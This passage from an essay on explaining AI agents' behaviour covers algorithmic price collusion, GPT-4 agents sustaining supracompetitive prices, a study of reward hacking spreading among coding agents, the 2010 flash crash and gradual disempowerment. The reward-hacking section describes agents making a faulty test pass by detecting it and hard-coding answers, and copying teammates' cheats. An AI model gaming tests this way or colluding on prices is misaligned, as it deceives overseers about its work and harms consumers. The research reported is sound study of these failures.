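High prices alone don't show that the algorithms colluded, since the algorithms might just have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. When both had settled at a price of 1.78, the other algorithm responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

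The most telling result came from small price cuts, after which both algorithms went lower still in the next period before raising their prices again. This makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain as a market merely settling down after a disturbance.

When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory, the algorithms could no longer punish rivals, and the profit gain nearly vanished. When they reduced *δ* to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of the remaining gain.

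All of this answers Woodward's what-if questions, and none of it required a short description of the algorithms. Calvano and colleagues had a complete description. A finished strategy is a table of 225 situations with a price for each, or about 880 bits, and they could read every row. They still found the strategies hard to describe, because the tables varied from session to session and the average table was almost flat, which hid the punishment. A coarse-grained pattern was more consistent. In 92 percent of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from any of the 225 situations. In the session they mapped in detail, prices typically fell first and then rose.

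Compressing the price record would not have explained the prices. In 64 percent of sessions, both firms ended up charging constant prices, and "1.78 every period" is about as short as a description can be. But it omits the threat of retaliation that keeps the price at that level, which can be seen only when one firm undercuts the other.

The main practical objection is that the algorithms are slow to settle. At one typical setting they took 850,000 periods on average, which would be more than 2,300 years for a firm that changed its price once a day, but less than two years for one that changed it every minute.

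Language models removed much of this objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market, where they reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The researchers also found that the agents kept prices high partly out of a concern to avoid price wars. Here, too, they learned what the price depended on by changing the agents' instructions, without having to explain how GPT-4 works.

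### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same approach on agents that write software, running 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. These agents read one another's work, as agents in an automated economy would, but they don't trade.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass.

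Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone, while 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents who saw it cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who didn't see it.

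The cheating rate was 94 percent among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4 percent among agents who saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added to the record that an audit had reversed its acceptance, and copying fell from 96 percent to 68 percent. Vaid offers two explanations, that acceptance works as permission and that the cheat shows agents a method that passes the test. Permission explains part of the copying, since copying fell when the acceptance was reversed, but it can't explain why most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected.

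Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not show that anyone's work had been accepted. Over the next four rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

This last comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid chose the first cheater but not which agents cheated later. If one network's problem was easier to cheat on, its agents would be more likely to cheat and more likely to have neighbors who did. Vaid did control whether the planted honest agents posted warnings, and the final share was 12 percent with warnings and 30 percent without them.

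The results hold only within limits that the experiments don't explain. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In Woodward's terms, the dependence isn't invariant under a change of model or, in the networks, a change of problem. Finding out why might require looking inside the models. Vaid began this with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, by measuring how closely its internal activity resembled its activity when it had permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

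Like Calvano and colleagues, Vaid didn't compress the agents into a shorter description. A manager can learn from the results which sentence to delete from the instructions, but nothing new about how the models' weights produce code.

### The afternoon of May 6, 2010

Researchers can rerun a simulated market as often as they like, but they can observe a real crash only once. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. Prices regained most of the loss within about half an hour.

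The two US agencies that regulate these markets, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint explanation that September. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading back and forth raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling when the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

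The exchange disputed that the fund's order had caused the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues concluded from the trading records that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but several economists doubt that his orders contributed much to the crash.

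Some of these explanations compete, while others answer different questions. The fund's order may explain why prices fell that afternoon and not the next. It explains less well why they fell so far, since the same fund had sold as many contracts earlier that year, over more than five hours, without a crash. Explaining the size of the fall requires the rule that tied the fund's selling to trading volume and the behavior of the programs on the other side of its trades. Craver and Kaplan's standard of relevance fits this case well, because each contrast requires different details.

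The most detailed account of the crash would be the full log of orders, second by second. Replaying the log reproduces every price, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the fund's order, because the other traders would have acted differently. An agent-based model, of the kind Epstein recommends, could rerun the afternoon with the order removed. The accuracy of the result would depend on how well the model's rules describe the way traders respond.

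### When agents adapt to the explanation

A short explanation may stop working once somebody uses it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past economic data are poor guides to new policies, because people change their behavior when policy changes. The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that, in percent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

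If people expect 2 percent inflation, a rise to 4 percent might lower unemployment from 5 percent to 4. Someone who looked only at the data would conclude that raising inflation by two points lowers unemployment by one. But if a government keeps inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5 percent. In his 1974 lecture, Hayek attacked the similar belief that a government can permanently ensure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He thought it was false despite its strong statistical support.

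Lucas's critique doesn't show that short explanations are bad. The formula that includes expectations is still short, and it holds under more interventions than the simple trade-off does. Lucas wanted models built on things that a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Such models are harder to build for AI agents, whose nearest equivalent to tastes may be a paragraph of instructions that the owner can rewrite in a minute.

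Regulators of pricing software face the same problem. A common proposal is to check whether an algorithm bases its prices on competitors' past prices, since it would seem to need that information to punish a rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* argues that this check may not be enough, because algorithms can learn to punish themselves for cutting prices. If regulators banned the use of competitors' past prices, firms might keep whichever algorithms still earned high profits, so the ban could fail even if nobody intended to collude.

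### What a regulator could learn

Suppose a regulator asks why a price in Calvano and colleagues' market fell from 1.78 to 1.54. On Chaitin's view, little can be said about a single move. The new price is one of 15, so specifying it takes about four bits, while the two algorithms' tables take about 1,760 bits. The tables become shorter than a plain record of both firms' prices only after 225 periods, and by then the record may well have an even shorter description that leaves out punishment.

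Kitcher would place the move in a pattern found in many other markets, where one firm cuts its price, its rival retaliates and both return to the old price. The regulator learns from this what kind of case it is, but not whether this particular fall in price was retaliation or, say, a response to lower costs.

Woodward's account gives a regulator the two facts it most needs for a decision. The price would have stayed at 1.78 if the other firm hadn't cut its own, and the high price itself depends on the algorithms' memory. A mechanist could add how the price fell. The algorithm looked up the row for the last two prices and chose the entry with the highest estimate, which it had learned by trial and error in earlier rounds. That account is complete and easy to follow for these algorithms, but a similar account of a language model would involve billions of weights. The regulator would probably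 have to settle for the instructions and the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the decision.

If no person could follow the full account, Craver would say that the price move still had an explanation, while Wilkenfeld would say that nobody understood it. This difference matters in practice to a regulator. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work and cooperation. As AI systems take over that work, people could gradually lose influence without any system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would also understand less and less of what these institutions do, making it harder to notice when something had gone wrong or know what to change.

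One reply, suggested by Hayek's work, is that nobody has ever understood an economy in detail. He thought prices were useful because they let people coordinate without that understanding. But people have usually been able to ask buyers and sellers what they were doing, and to grasp the general principle by which the economy worked. If they could no longer do either, a regulator might have to rely on an AI system to predict the effects of a new rule, much like Hayek's machine for predicting brains. The prediction could be excellent, but the regulator would be trusting one AI system to assess others.

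A regulator might understand a market perfectly but lack the power to change it, or have the power to run useful tests on agents that nobody understands. For example, if firms had to hand over copies of their pricing agents, the regulator could force one to cut its price in a simulated market and watch how the others responded. The test would be informative only if the agents behaved the same way there as in the real market.
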